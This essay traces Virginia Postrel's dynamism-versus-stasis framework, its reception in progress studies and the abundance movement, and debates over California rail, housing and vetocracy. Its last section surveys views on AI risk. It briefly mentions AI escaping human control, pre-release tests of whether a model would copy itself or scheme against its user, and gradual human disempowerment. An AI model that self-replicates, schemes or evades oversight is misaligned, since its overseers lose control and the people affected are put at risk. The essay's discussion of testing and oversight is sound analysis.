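# Virginia Postrel's dynamism in progress studies and the abundance movement, and its bearing on AI risk

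## What Postrel means by dynamism and stasis

Virginia Postrel is an American journalist and author who edited the libertarian magazine Reason from July 1989 to January 2000, according to Doucet in *Dynamists vs. Stasists*. In her first book, *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), she argued that left and right had become poor guides to political conflict, and that a more telling division was between people who trust open-ended trial and error and people who want someone to steer the future or restore the past. She calls trust in trial and error "dynamism" and the wish to control or prevent change "stasis," whose supporters are "stasists."

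Two movements that arose long after the book have made it relevant again. Progress studies is a community that studies and promotes material and scientific progress. It takes its name from a 2019 article by the economist Tyler Cowen and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison. The abundance movement is a looser set of writers and groups, many of them centre-left, who want more housing, energy and invention and a government able to deliver them. Both now face the question of AI risk, the danger that advanced AI leads to catastrophe through misuse, loss of human control or an extreme concentration of power.

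### Where the line falls

On her page for the book *The Future & Its Enemies* (1998), Postrel describes dynamism as support for an open-ended society in which creative and enterprising people, working under predictable rules, make progress in unpredictable ways. Stasis is the ideal of a controlled, uniform society that changes only with a central authority's permission. The two sides differ over whether the rules or the results should be predictable.

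Postrel's dynamism centres on learning, though readers have often taken it for a simple liking of change. She complained of this to Powell in a 2022 interview, *Can Liberalism Make Peace Between the Future and Its Enemies*. People start companies or rearrange their lives and find that it was a bad idea, she said, so she wants criticism and competition as well as freedom to try. Stasists, for their part, may be quite happy with economic growth so long as it follows a known and predictable course, as the economist Lynne Kiesling points out in Knowledge Problem's *Progress and Its Enemies* (2024).

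Trade and immigration were Postrel's main evidence that the division cuts across left and right. Pat Buchanan, the nationalist conservative, and Ralph Nader, the left-wing consumer advocate, both opposed international trade agreements. Nativists who disliked foreign cultures and environmentalists who feared population growth both opposed immigration. In *The libertarian prophet of the abundance movement, with Virginia Postrel* (Kabaservice, 2025), Postrel explained that one person objects to newcomers because they consume resources and another because they don't speak English, but both conclude that people are the problem. She also said that the Sierra Club, a large environmental group, had since purged its anti-immigration members and views as the left's other commitments came to matter more.

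### Reactionaries and technocrats

In the book, Postrel divides stasists into reactionaries and technocrats. Reactionaries value stability above all and want to preserve or restore an earlier order, such as that of the 1950s, the Middle Ages or life before farming. Her standard example is E. F. Schumacher, whose 1970s bestseller *Small Is Beautiful* argued for small, self-sufficient communities. Technocrats value control. They are for the future, and often for technology, but they want experts to plan the future's course.

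Postrel saw Bill Clinton's campaign promise of a "bridge to the 21st century" as a perfect technocratic image. She told the C-SPAN host Brian Lamb in *The Future and Its Enemies* (1999) that a bridge is a static structure that engineers build from blueprints, and that building one presumes everyone is at point A, everyone is going to point B and somebody already knows where point B is. The difficulty is clearer in the older case of Jean-Baptiste Colbert, finance minister to Louis XIV, who paid scientists to improve French dyes but also dictated how dyers had to work. Postrel told Hersey in *Celebrating Progress and Combating Complacency* that a dyer who must follow the prescribed method cannot discover a better one.

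Postrel traces modern technocracy to the large railroads and manufacturers of the industrial age. Their managers ran huge operations from the top with great success, and reformers concluded that a whole society could work the same way. She says technocrats have been the largest group in democratic politics ever since, so both dynamists and reactionaries need them as allies. In the late 1990s, many centre-left technocrats sided with dynamists on the internet, and few attempts to restrict it succeeded.

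This group was missing from the first version of the theory. In April 1990, after reading green political theory for the twentieth anniversary of Earth Day, Postrel published an article in the Washington Post, *The Ideology Shuffle* (1990), that had only two camps. One saw economic growth as desirable and accepted the disorder that came with it. The other, "the prophets of 'sustainability'", warned of limits and treated the economy as zero-sum. The test was whether a person wanted growth. By 1998 it had become how a person thought growth should come about, which reclassifies many people. Someone who wants a capable government to build more houses and power lines meets the 1990 test but may well fail the later one. Postrel told Kabaservice that the abundance movement would have landed on the dynamist side under the original scheme, although in her review of the movement's best-known book she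 found much of its thinking technocratic.

In the 1990 article, Postrel also predicted that trade, immigration, urban growth and above all environmentalism would become the most contentious issues of the decade. Trade and immigration did come to split both parties. She also expected dynamism to do far better than stasis at the ballot box, though she reported in the same article that Californians had approved 70 percent of recent local growth-control measures. That prediction was less accurate. Thirty-five years later, she told Kabaservice that the state's anti-growth movement had "succeeded magnificently" and that it was a poor time, electorally, for people with her views.

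### Why she trusts trial and error

Postrel's case for dynamism begins with a claim she takes from the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek, that knowledge of people's work, circumstances and wants is scattered among them and that they cannot put much of it into words. She pictures the stasist view of knowledge as a palm tree, with a thick trunk of things everybody knows and a few fronds of specialist knowledge on top. She pictures her own view as a spreading elm, whose branches stand for the scattered knowledge. A planner can gather what everybody knows but not what is scattered. Market prices let people act on one another's knowledge without anyone collecting it, which is why Hayek compared a market to a telecommunications system.

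An admiring review, also titled *The Future and Its Enemies*, quotes at length Postrel's best historical illustration, a dispute over freight rates. In 1910 the lawyer Louis Brandeis persuaded federal regulators to refuse the railroads a rate increase. An expert witness had testified that "scientific management" could save them a million dollars a day. The railroad managers knew their business but could not explain well enough why factory methods would do little for a railroad. By 1917–18 the companies were in such trouble that the federal government took them over, and it soon raised rates by about as much as the companies had requested since 1910. The story supports Postrel's point that the regulators lacked knowledge the managers had. It is weaker evidence that central authorities never learn, since officials did correct the mistake, though about eight years late and at the railroads'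 expense.

Scattered knowledge explains why central plans miss things, but not why the need for new trials never ends. To explain that, Postrel draws on Henry Petroski, a civil engineer who wrote that "form follows failure" in the evolution of everyday objects. Once people have a thing, even one that works just as its designer intended, they notice its faults and want it improved. On this view, neither a design nor a society can ever be final and perfect.

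Postrel takes from the economist Paul Romer the idea that improvements come from recombination. Progress depends less on the stock of materials than on the number of ways people can combine materials and ideas, which grows explosively as ingredients are added. Twenty ingredients, each either used or left out, allow more than a million mixtures. Postrel grants that the supply of improvements may not be literally infinite but thinks it might as well be, and it is too large for any planning office to search.

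Most of those combinations will be worthless, so Postrel's argument requires a way to reject failures as much as it requires freedom to experiment. In her scheme, rules provide the way to reject failures.

### The five dynamist rules

Postrel worked out the rules by asking what very different learning systems had in common, among them markets, science, adaptable buildings and computer programs that simulate evolution. Reason printed the chapter in adapted form as *The Bonds of Life*. Put in plainer words than hers, dynamist rules do five things:

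1. They let individuals and groups act on what they themselves know. New York broke this rule in 1966, when it required the hairdresser Vidal Sassoon to pass a licensing test in techniques that his own method had made obsolete.
2. They apply to simple, general-purpose units that people can combine in many ways. A shipping container holds chainsaws or dolls equally well, and the internet's basic protocols carry any kind of data.
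3. They let people make lasting promises that others can understand, believe and enforce. Peruvians without legal title to their land could not mortgage it to start a business.
4. They protect criticism, competition and feedback. Toyota learned in 1970 that Volkswagen changed the dies on a large press in two hours, half Toyota's own time, and eventually got the job down to three minutes.
5. They provide a general framework inside which people can set up more specific rules that compete with one another. McDonald's may insist on identical french fries everywhere because diners can eat elsewhere.

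The rules about promises and nested frameworks allow for stability as well as change. People need to make commitments before they can try anything large, and an organisation can be completely rigid as long as its members can leave. Postrel borrows a comparison from the writer Stewart Brand, who described buildings as layers that change at different speeds, from the furniture, which moves daily, to the foundation, which hardly ever changes. Fundamental rules should change as rarely as the foundation, so they have to be very general.

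Postrel's rule protecting feedback covers both spoken criticism and the criticism implied when a rival offers something better. It also bars people from running experiments while sheltered from the effects of their own failures. A company that kept the gains from a risky product and passed the losses to others would be breaking this rule. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, applies Postrel's five rules to AI policy in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025).

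### Neighbouring ideas

Postrel argues that people build on what they inherit and want a future that keeps what they like about the past. Indigenous women in Guatemala, for example, now wear factory-made polyester blouses that still look unmistakably Maya, and she thinks people normally combine tradition with novelty in this way when they have the choice. Her dynamism differs from the modernist faith in progress that cleared old neighbourhoods for towers and motorways, because she rejects the blank slate on which that faith relied.

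Dynamism is closer to libertarianism. Postrel told Lamb that most libertarians are dynamists but not all dynamists are libertarians, and she accepts either label for herself. She disagrees with libertarians who regard the state as the enemy. She told Kabaservice that her politics had never aimed at destroying the state, and that much public anger comes from governments losing the ability to do their jobs. James Ceaser, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, noted a deeper difference in his Washington Examiner review, *Forward to the Future*. In his view, a libertarian treats individual liberty as the highest end, whereas Postrel seems to value it mainly for the progress it brings.

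Edmund Phelps, a Nobel laureate in economics, made dynamism a theme of his later work. He stresses that a dynamic economy gives people more ways to find satisfaction in their lives. Postrel makes a similar point in a chapter on play and thinks she and Phelps are "on the same general wavelength", though she used the word first. She also applies the term beyond the economy, to science, fashion and the English language.

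"American dynamism" means something different from Postrel's dynamism. Katherine Boyle, a partner at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), coined the phrase, according to the firm's profile of her, *Katherine Boyle*. Postrel understands it to mean technology for national security and law enforcement, together with faster government purchasing. The firm's description, in *America is Building again*, centres on defence and industry but also includes housing and education. All of these are meant to serve the national interest, a purpose the investors name in advance. Postrel's dynamism has no such purpose. A dynamist society can include a fund with a mission, as it can include a chain restaurant, but the fund's mission does not define the society.

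### Is "technocrat" too broad?

Early reviewers liked the book's energy but doubted its division between dynamism and stasis. Kirkus Reviews (1998) asked whether a complex world could divide so neatly, and accused Postrel of repeating that she was right without engaging those who would challenge her. Ceaser complained that she did not acknowledge the "architects" behind the spontaneous order she praised. Her own examples partly support him, since engineers deliberately designed the internet's protocols to be open and officials laid out San Francisco's street grid. She would have to answer that these people designed a framework and left the contents to others. That is a reasonable answer, but it means she disagrees with technocrats about how much to design and at which level, not about whether to design at all.

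Postrel has conceded much of the Kirkus point. She told Powell that the categories are a model, "the map, not the landscape", and that most people mix them. The same voter may want to free housebuilders and regulate drugs tightly. But the technocrat category is still very broad. It includes Colbert, Clinton, conservatives who use zoning to protect single-family suburbs, and anyone who feels that government should ban what is dangerous and subsidise what is good. Postrel says that for many people this view is common sense. The admiring review suggests splitting technocrats into ideologues, who have a theory of what the future should look like, and pragmatists, who assume that someone has to be in charge. The split would help, because evidence that nobody has to be in charge might persuade a pragmatist.

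Another problem is that technocrats can ally with either side, so classing them all under stasis does little to predict where they will stand on the next issue. The cruder 1990 scheme better identifies the people who now want to build. "Stasis" is a useful word for the habit of fixing the outcome and shutting out feedback, but as the name of a camp it groups officials who set a goal and leave the means open with officials who dictate both.

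Postrel and her husband, the economist Steven Postrel, have disagreed over how to apply these ideas. When the political scientists Steven Teles and Rob Saldin published an essay on the "abundance faction", he called most of it a "technocratic screed". In *The Technocratic Temptation*, she wrote that this reading was too harsh, but she shared his worry that the abundance coalition too often ignores the information in market prices. Her example was Chavez Ravine in Los Angeles, a largely Mexican-American neighbourhood that officials emptied in a slum-clearance programme and that became the site of Dodger Stadium. She asked today's builders to leave most building to markets, hold government projects to a high burden of proof, and pay true market prices for any land they take.

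## How progress studies and abundance writers took up her ideas

There is good evidence that Postrel influenced progress studies. Leading figures in that community have read *The Future and Its Enemies*, invited her to speak about it and published her newer work. Her influence on the abundance movement is harder to establish. Ezra Klein, the movement's best-known writer, has read the book, but he sides with its technocrats. He could have gotten most of the ideas he shares with her from other sources.

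Postrel speaks of a single "Progress and Abundance movement", but she told Kabaservice that people left of centre tend to say "abundance", while "progress" attracts more libertarians and more of Silicon Valley. The political analyst Ruy Teixeira noticed much the same difference at the progress community's 2025 conference. His remarks in the Roots of Progress Institute's *Progress Conference 2025* describe the crowd as "entrepreneurial, as opposed to technocratic" and more politically mixed than the abundance circles he knew. There is some overlap, as Derek Thompson, Klein's co-author, was one of the speakers.

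### Her place in progress studies

Jason Crawford founded the Roots of Progress Institute, which runs the annual conference. In a short note, he wrote that the most interesting idea in Postrel's book was that stasists are a coalition of technocrats and reactionaries. He added that reactionaries often borrow technocratic methods, such as demanding detailed compliance with bureaucratic standards.

Crawford suggested combining this idea with his own view of the 1960s. In the interview *Make the future bright again*, he said that the counterculture saw that the technological optimists of the day were also authoritarian, and it rejected progress along with the authoritarianism. Postrel's pair of terms also appears in Danny Crichton's summary of another interview with Crawford, *Industrial literacy and the fate of American progress*, where the two discuss why technocrats and reactionaries can both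 be wrong about managing technology. Given his note, Crawford probably borrowed the pair from Postrel, although both words are common enough that he could have paired them himself.

James Pethokoukis, who wrote *The Conservative Futurist* (2023), presented her ideas of dynamism and stasis as a way to understand current politics in the podcast *Virginia Postrel* (2022). He interviewed her again in January 2025 about the deregulation movement, Elon Musk, electric cars and the pitfalls of top-down innovation, according to Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #45*.

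The first Progress Conference drew more than 200 people to Berkeley in October 2024. The speaker list in the Roots of Progress Institute's *Progress Conference 2024* identifies Postrel as the author of *The Future and Its Enemies*, although she had published three books since. Lynne Kiesling, who also spoke there, reported in Knowledge Problem that Postrel's talk was about the ideas in that book. In her own reading of it, Kiesling compared dynamism to biological evolution, which has no goal. She also tied it to the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey's "equality of permission", the freedom of anyone to "have a go", and to an argument from another speaker, Eli Dourado, that ideas have become harder to use because rules are too cautious. Kiesling does not discuss the five dynamist rules, so her essay covers the freedom to try things much more than how a society weeds out its failures.

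Postrel now writes for the movement as well as speaking to it. She is a contributing editor of *Works in Progress*, a magazine whose writers she described to Kabaservice as "more like me" than the investors behind American dynamism. Its first print edition carried her new history column, on a set of engravings from 1588 that celebrated discoveries new to Europeans. A later column covered a circular problem in early television, where viewers wanted programmes, programmes needed advertising money, and advertisers wanted viewers. She has written about trying to get "mundane progress taken seriously" in the movement, and these columns are part of that effort.

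So is her podcast with Charles Mann, who wrote *1491*. It came out of preparations for a session at the Progress Conference in October 2025, where she interviewed him about his articles on the hidden systems that supply electricity, water, food and public health. Postrel writes in *Everyday Abundance* (2026) that she looked for a sponsor at a conference in Washington that September, and that the Abundance Institute, a small organisation based largely in Utah, agreed to pay before she and Mann went on stage. The first three of eight episodes were out by June 2026. They illustrate her open-ended idea of progress. The one on grocery shopping, for example, goes from packaged goods and self-service shops to the shopping cart and the barcode. According to the Roots of Progress Institute, the Abundance Institute and *Works in Progress* were among the partners in the 2026 conference.

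None of this shows that Cowen and Collison had her book in mind when they proposed the field in 2019, or that her ideas produced the successes its members celebrate. The blogger Scott Alexander, whose conference notes the Roots of Progress Institute excerpts, pointed out that campaigners for more housing predate progress studies and that people in the solar industry don't know it exists. He suspects a common cause, which is that Silicon Valley brought together people who liked technology, and some of those who got rich spent their money on working out where technological advance comes from.

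### A conjecture about the 1970s

Crawford also prompted Postrel's newest theory. At a public discussion in 2025, he asked her why Americans turned against growth around 1970, even though earlier progress had made people demand more of it. Her essay *The world of tomorrow* had blamed technocratic overreach and the complacency of people who grew up amid post-war plenty, but it had not explained why they became complacent.

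Others had tried to explain the turn away from technologies that extend human mastery over the physical world. Brink Lindsey, who coined the term "anti-Promethean backlash" for it, suggested that secure people care more about self-expression and that people with more possessions worry more about losing them. The columnist Megan McArdle suggested that progress had been too successful, since a third bathroom doesn't change a family's life the way indoor plumbing does. In *Why the Anti-Promethean Backlash?* (2025), Postrel objected that Lindsey's reasons do not explain why the turn came in 1970 and not in 1950.

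Her own explanation is that the United States severely restricted immigration in 1924, so Americans born from the late 1920s onward grew up with few newcomers their own age who were striving for a better life. They took prosperity for granted and were more willing to listen to people who distrusted it. Postrel later found that the immigrant share of the population reached its lowest point in 1970, the year of the first Earth Day.

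This is a conjecture, as Postrel acknowledges. The dates fit, but they come from one country, which she does not compare with countries that had different immigration histories. California is also a difficult case for her idea. She reports that renewed migration to the state in the 1980s, much of it from abroad, set off its growth-control movement. She attributes the movement to people who had accepted a more static America and were trying to preserve it. But if both a shortage of immigrants and a new wave of them can lead to restrictions, it is hard to see what pattern of migration would count against the idea.

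Lindsey made a similar point when Postrel repeated the theory in *Everyday ambition, everyday abundance, with Virginia Postrel* (2026). He said that after fifty years of mass immigration, he wasn't seeing things unwind. He also suggested that two world wars and the threat of nuclear annihilation had turned intellectuals against technology. Postrel replied that restrictions are hard to remove once in place. She said of her own theory, "It might be true. Who knows?"

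Economists' measures show that productivity growth slowed from about the same time, but this is a separate puzzle from the change in attitudes. Astral Codex Ten's *Notes From The Progress Studies Conference* lists social attitudes, over-regulation and the exhaustion of a few big inventions as possible explanations, and concludes that nobody knows what caused the slowdown.

### Klein and Thompson's *Abundance*

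In *Abundance* (2025), Klein and Thompson call for "a liberalism that builds". They argue that Democrats spent decades helping people pay for houses, degrees and health care while regulation held down the supply, so the subsidies mostly raised prices. They want more housing, clean energy and nuclear power, and they reject shrinking the economy as a way to fight climate change.

Postrel reviewed the book warmly in *Lawn-Sign Liberalism vs. Supply-Side Progressivism*, published in Reason. She and its authors agree that more is better than less and that one person's gain need not be another's loss, and she wrote that these beliefs now make them allies. They are also closer to her on growth than the word "technocrat" suggests. They write that growth makes the future radically different from the past, whereas the technocrats in her own book want growth to follow a known course.

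The only evidence that she influenced them is a single encounter. In 2022 Klein moderated a panel she was on at a conference of the Breakthrough Institute, a group that looks to technology to solve environmental problems. By her account, he cited *The Future and Its Enemies*, remarked on how much they disagreed and told her, "I am a technocrat." He had coined the term "supply-side progressivism" the year before, and it is unclear from her account when he read her book. Neither her review nor the Kabaservice interview mentions any citation of her in *Abundance*, although Kabaservice asked directly whether she saw her own lineage in the debate. She made the weaker claim that her ideas were "having a revival". The encounter does establish that Klein knew her argument before *Abundance* came out and had accepted the label she meant as a criticism.

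Klein and Thompson disagree with Postrel about what should restrain officials. They admire how Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, dealt with a bridge on Interstate 95 that collapsed after a tanker truck exploded. He declared an emergency, waived the usual rules on bidding and environmental reports, and had the road rebuilt in 12 days. They conclude that government should justify itself by its results. Postrel answers that even a wise and virtuous "abundance czar" will make serious mistakes if neither rules nor competition restrain him, and that such mistakes are why rules accumulate. The bridge was also an easy case, because its past traffic showed that it was worth rebuilding, whereas a new project has no such record.

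### The railway that California did not finish

California's high-speed railway is the clearest example of their disagreement. Klein and Thompson note that China built more than 23,000 miles of track while California was failing to complete 500. They blame the state's procedures for the failure and assume that the line would be worth having.

Postrel asks how anyone would know whether a project is worth what it costs. When a company sells a product, the price people will pay shows roughly what it is worth to them, and the company loses money if that is less than it costs. Without such a test, a planner can count miles of track but cannot tell whether passengers would have preferred something else. She writes that China has also built cities that nobody wants to live in and the capacity to make more steel than it can profitably sell. These examples are a fair warning against judging a country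 by its output, but they don't show that China's trains run empty.

She makes the same complaint about electric-car chargers, with weaker evidence. The Biden administration promised 500,000 charging stations, and two years later seven were running. Klein and Thompson regret the delay and fear that Donald Trump will get the credit when the rest open. Postrel cites the Democratic pollster Celinda Lake, who found that boasting about the chargers moved voters toward the Republicans, in part because many women feared that an electric car would leave them stranded. But chargers can be useful even if boasting about them loses votes, and drivers who fear being stranded have a reason to want more of them. The strong sales of hybrid cars, which Postrel also mentions, are better evidence of what people want.

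Klein and Thompson offer a general defence of public planning, which Postrel quotes. They argue that markets on their own cannot distinguish between wealth from burning coal and wealth from better batteries, and will not fund risky technologies whose benefits go mainly to society as a whole. The argument applies well to railways. A fare reflects what the trip is worth to the passenger, but not the cleaner air or emptier roads that other people enjoy. The prices of the alternatives are misleading too, since most drivers pay nothing extra to use a crowded road at rush hour. And people cannot learn much about a line from Los Angeles to San Francisco by building a tenth of it. Somebody has to decide in advance whether to build it, and voters can at least remove a government that decides badly. California voters approved nearly $10 billion in bonds for the project in 2008. Postrel cannot dismiss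 that vote, because she told Kabaservice that elections, like markets, are emergent processes.

She could fairly reply that one vote on a forecast is poor feedback. The expected cost later rose far above the estimates voters had seen, and no investor or rival forced the state to ask again whether the line was worth it. She has a better tool for pollution, a carbon tax, which charges people for the damage their fuel does and lets them choose between a train, a plane and a hybrid. She faults Klein and Thompson for preferring central direction even to that. But a carbon tax would not fund early research that competitors can copy, or assemble a route across hundreds of miles of other people's land. The case for public planning is strongest for tasks like these. Even there, planners can learn from the fares people already pay and from charges on busy roads, so Postrel is right that they should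 ask whether a project is worth building before they ask how to speed it up.

### Vetocracy

Vetocracy, a system in which many parties can block a project and few can approve it, is hard to fit into Postrel's categories. Klein and Thompson's main example is the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, which required environmental reports for substantial government projects. In 1972 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the act also covered a private developer's condominiums and shops because the developer needed a permit. The ruling gave opponents of private building a powerful new way to fight it.

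Kabaservice raised the difficulty that a hearing at which neighbours object to a building can look like the bottom-up process Postrel favours, with people who have local knowledge standing up to a powerful builder. She replied that vetocracy is minority rule "masquerading as" grassroots government. Activist groups and people with time to attend hearings are heard, while most people, who would express their wishes by voting or buying, take no part. She granted that this was not the classic technocracy of insulated experts but said the effects were very similar.

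Her two types of stasist fit vetocracy badly. No expert plans the outcome, and many objectors want only to keep their street as it is, not to restore an earlier order. Crawford's remark about reactionaries who use technocratic methods fits better, since a neighbour who sues over an environmental report is using an expert procedure to prevent change. Postrel's rules explain the problem better than her camps do. Critics give people reasons to change their minds and competitors give them alternatives, but a veto stops an experiment before anyone can learn from it. The person who casts the veto is also seldom harmed by the resulting lack of homes.

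Still, "minority rule" is not a sufficient criticism, because minorities sometimes need a veto. The residents of Chavez Ravine had no effective veto, and an election would not necessarily have saved their homes. Requiring the city to pay whatever price the owners asked would have given the owners some protection, but not their tenants. Postrel herself says that rules accumulate because of officials' mistakes, which implies that some of these obstacles began as safeguards. To distinguish safeguards from obstacles, she needs a better test than how many people took part.

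Resemblance is also easiest to mistake for influence here. Postrel discussed the problem in 1998, before the abundance writers did, but she took it from the journalist Jonathan Rauch's *Demosclerosis*, and Rauch had drawn on the economist Mancur Olson. Anyone who started from Olson could have reached the same complaint without her.

### Housing and state capacity

Postrel regards the housing alliance with YIMBYs ("yes in my back yard"), who support building new homes, as the strongest in the movement. She and the technocrats can agree on housing because high rents already show that people want more of it, and the next step is usually to lift a ban, which doesn't require a plan. Even so, she thinks Klein and Thompson pay too little attention to what can be learned from prices about the kinds of housing people want. *Zoning Abolition, AI Advances, and a Cultural Confidence Contest* introduces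 her interview with Nolan Gray, who would abolish zoning in the United States but keep land-use planning. His proposal fits her distinction between a public framework and private choices within it.

When Kabaservice asked Postrel what could counter the politics of nostalgia, she answered "Cheap housing", reasoning that young people who cannot afford to settle down become pessimistic and angry. She had told Powell that Los Angeles residents who keep their neighbourhoods unchanged may find that their grandchildren live in Texas. By mid-2025, she thought the YIMBYs were the most effective part of the movement but had yet to win anything really big.

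Her support for state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its tasks, is more qualified. Tyler Cowen has urged libertarians to adopt the cause under the name "state capacity libertarianism", and Kabaservice asked Postrel whether people on the centre-right should accept a stronger state now that some on the centre-left accept deregulation. She agreed that an incompetent government is bad whatever one thinks of government. People want to register a car without a long wait, get help quickly when they call 911, and have a Pentagon that can adapt to drone warfare.

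Her reservations are about the means. Klein and Thompson would give officials more discretion. Postrel would rather expose agencies to some form of competition, because new programmes often start out efficient and then, like private organisations, add layers until they slow down. She recalled Bobby Ray Inman, a veteran national-security official, saying that once nobody wants to make a mistake, no one can make a decision. More discretion might help such an official, but only if an honest failure wouldn't end his career. Competition is also hard to arrange for a service like 911. Olson's work suggests that losing a world war can clear away a country's accumulated layers, as it did in Japan, but Postrel called this "not a very practical approach". She told Kabaservice that she had no easy answer, "or even a difficult one".

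## What Postrel and the two movements say about AI risk

Most of the people Scott Alexander spoke to at the first Progress Conference, in October 2024, worried about AI safety but supported AI anyway. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten that they understood how an intelligence explosion might work, with AI speeding up the research that improves AI, but didn't really know where it would lead. He attributed their awkward support to "some generic loyalty to Progress". He joked that such people expect AI to threaten humanity within ten years and will fight hard to shorten that to five. He admitted to a little of the same impulse and said he would always be slightly suspicious of anyone without it.

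Alexander warned that his sample may have been biased. He wrote that either everyone at a supposedly general conference was talking about AI, or he had somehow found the people who were.

The guests he describes accepted safety and environmental regulation but thought the existing rules were badly designed. In 1973, for example, the United States banned supersonic flight over land rather than loud sonic booms, so the ban also covered later aircraft whose booms people barely notice. Nuclear regulators require as much safety as is "reasonably achievable", so a company with a cheaper design may have to spend the savings on more safety. The reformers wanted a fixed standard that a company could meet. That approach depends on measuring the harm. A noise limit is easy to write, but nobody has a comparable measure of how likely an AI system is to escape human control.

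One session covered SB 1047, a California bill to regulate AI that the governor had recently vetoed. Alexander learned there that the big AI companies' location in California hardly mattered. New York or Texas could have passed the same bill, because companies would rather comply than lose a large state's customers. Threats to leave California over the bill therefore made little sense. He also found that even people whose careers centred on thwarting Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, respected him.

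The 2025 conference had a track on AI. Anton Leicht, a fellow of the organising institute, reported on it in an essay excerpted in the Roots of Progress Institute's *AI Protopia* (2025). He expected AI to run into trouble as it moved from the fast-moving technology industry into slow and difficult institutions. Overcoming this would take the ability to build shortcuts quickly and "the wisdom to realize when a shortcut is a mistake". For Leicht, this balance separates the progress movement from both statism and accelerationism, the belief in deliberately speeding up technology. The trouble he describes is friction with institutions rather than loss of control over the technology.

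Judging by their descriptions, the seven talks the institute lists from the track were mostly about putting AI to use. Researchers discussed how it could speed up science, and policy analysts how it could improve government. Nico Perrino, a free-speech advocate, asked whether courts would leave AI as free as the internet or restrict it like broadcasting. In an article published alongside the talks, the policy analyst Dean Ball described how courts in the northern states once helped American railways by making farmers, rather than railway companies, pay for the fences that kept livestock off the tracks. Ball asks whether judge-made law can balance innovation and accountability as well for AI. His example shows that the balance can favour the innovator, since the farmers paid for a danger that the trains had created.

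Conversations outside the talks covered the dangers in more depth. *Inside the Minds Building the Future*, by an attendee who spoke to more than 80 of the guests, reports that almost everyone working in AI expected systems that match the best human experts at most computer work within two to ten years. The writer thought that far more capable systems might follow a few years later and would need to share human values closely. One guest asked what prompt you would give a superintelligence before sending it out to act without humans. Others asked who should be liable if an AI agent hired computing power from a rogue nation, and whether laws that are tolerable under loose enforcement would become oppressive if AI enforced them all. The writer himself works on aligning AI with human values, so he may have steered some of these conversations.

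Both accounts are impressions without survey data, and AI changed a great deal afterwards, so they are poor evidence of what guests thought at the third conference. The Roots of Progress Institute's *Progress Conference 2026* announced that conference for 8–11 October 2026, with about 400 people.

### Andreessen's case against slowing down

Marc Andreessen co-founded a16z, the venture-capital firm behind the phrase "American dynamism". In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he argued that AI could prevent deaths from many common causes, including car crashes and pandemics, so any slowing of AI "will cost lives". He called deaths that AI would have prevented if it had not been delayed "a form of murder".

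Andreessen did not weigh those deaths against the ones that a dangerous system might cause. He listed "existential risk," "sustainability" and "tech ethics" as names for a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology. He said people have always been and always will be the masters of technology, but gave no argument that this would hold for machines more intelligent than their makers. His firm also has money at stake, and one of its partners, Anjney Midha, spoke at the 2025 conference about what he had learned from investing in AI companies.

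Parts of the manifesto closely resemble Postrel's work. Andreessen calls the market a "discovery machine" and says, following Hayek, that central planners lack the knowledge held by people close to the buyer. He ends with a list, in place of notes, of "Patron Saints of Techno-Optimism" whose work he thinks will make readers techno-optimists too. The list includes Postrel, along with Hayek, Paul Romer and Stewart Brand, all of whom she drew on in her book. It shows that Andreessen admires her, but it isn't evidence that she shares his view of AI.

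Postrel reposted the manifesto and later published some reservations, linking to a reply she called thoughtful, by Jason Kuznicki of the think tank TechFreedom. She wrote that manifestos are "more vigorous than rigorous" and that, like glamour, they inspire partly by leaving out the difficulties. She had also considered objecting to another name on the list, Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian Futurist who called for the destruction of museums and for war for its own sake. She saw in him an extreme case of the modernist urge to destroy what earlier generations had made instead of building on it. Her short note doesn't mention AI, so it neither endorses nor rejects what Andreessen wrote about it.

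Andreessen's list of enemies suggests one reason why people who favour progress in general also defend AI. He regards the campaign against civilian nuclear power as perhaps the most catastrophic mistake Western society has made in his lifetime, and blames the precautionary principle, the idea that a new technology should wait until it has been shown to be safe. Someone who believes that public fear spreads from one technology to the next may hesitate to admit that any of them is dangerous, because making an exception for AI might strengthen the people who block reactors and housing.

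This explains at best part of what Alexander saw. The people he met freely admitted the danger to him, and they could ask for better rules on aircraft noise without opposing aircraft. Some of them may have judged that the likely benefits of AI were worth the risk.

### Crawford's view of safety

Jason Crawford's position is closer to the mood that Alexander and Leicht describe. He set it out in *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, a book he published online chapter by chapter. According to his page for the book, the last chapter came out in October 2025, and a revised edition from MIT Press was announced that December.

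In *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*, Crawford includes "rogue AI", along with pollution and radiation, among the problems that progress creates. He recommends "solutionism", which means investigating problems at the first hint of them and then working hard to solve them. He denies that safety competes with progress. Testing delays drugs, but he argues that the purpose of a drug is health, so a society that tests its drugs is making more progress even if it releases fewer.

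His best example is electrical fires. People expected electricity to be safer than candles and oil lamps, but in the late nineteenth century insurers were losing heavily on buildings they had thought safe, and some suspected a wave of arson. By the early 1890s they had traced the fires to faulty wiring and appliances. The insurers then sponsored a testing organisation, Underwriters' Laboratories. It bent and soaked wires, inspected factories and bought products in shops to check that makers weren't sending it special samples. One cheap toaster caught fire within six minutes. By 1923 the laboratory was labelling more than half a billion items a year.

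Crawford calls the outside organisations that test AI models "the Underwriters' Laboratories of AI". He notes that OpenAI tested its o1 model before release to see whether it would help people commit crimes or make weapons, could copy itself to another computer, or would scheme against its user. The comparison gives grounds for optimism about what testers can achieve, but the insurers behind Underwriters' Laboratories had a strong reason to fund good tests because they paid for fire damage. Crawford doesn't identify anyone with a similar incentive to fund good tests of AI.

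Crawford differs most clearly from Andreessen over a pause in genetic research. Biologists who had learned to combine DNA from different organisms realised that they might create dangerous germs. They called for a voluntary halt to the riskiest experiments until experts could agree on precautions, which they did in 1975 at a meeting at Asilomar, California. Crawford praises the biologists for this, so he accepts that scientists can serve progress by pausing their work, though he does not call for a similar pause in AI. He says AI companies could now be doing both too much and too little for safety, because they might be spending effort on minor risks, or on tests that only reassure the public, while ignoring major risks.

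In a later chapter, *AI can dramatically expand human agency* (2025), Crawford addresses the fear that people will gradually lose power without any sudden disaster. He is responding to the paper "Gradual Disempowerment", which warns that AI might do so much, so quickly, that humans could no longer understand or correct it. Crawford thinks people can remain in charge as a board of directors does, by setting goals, questioning the advice they get, ordering audits and replacing models that perform badly.

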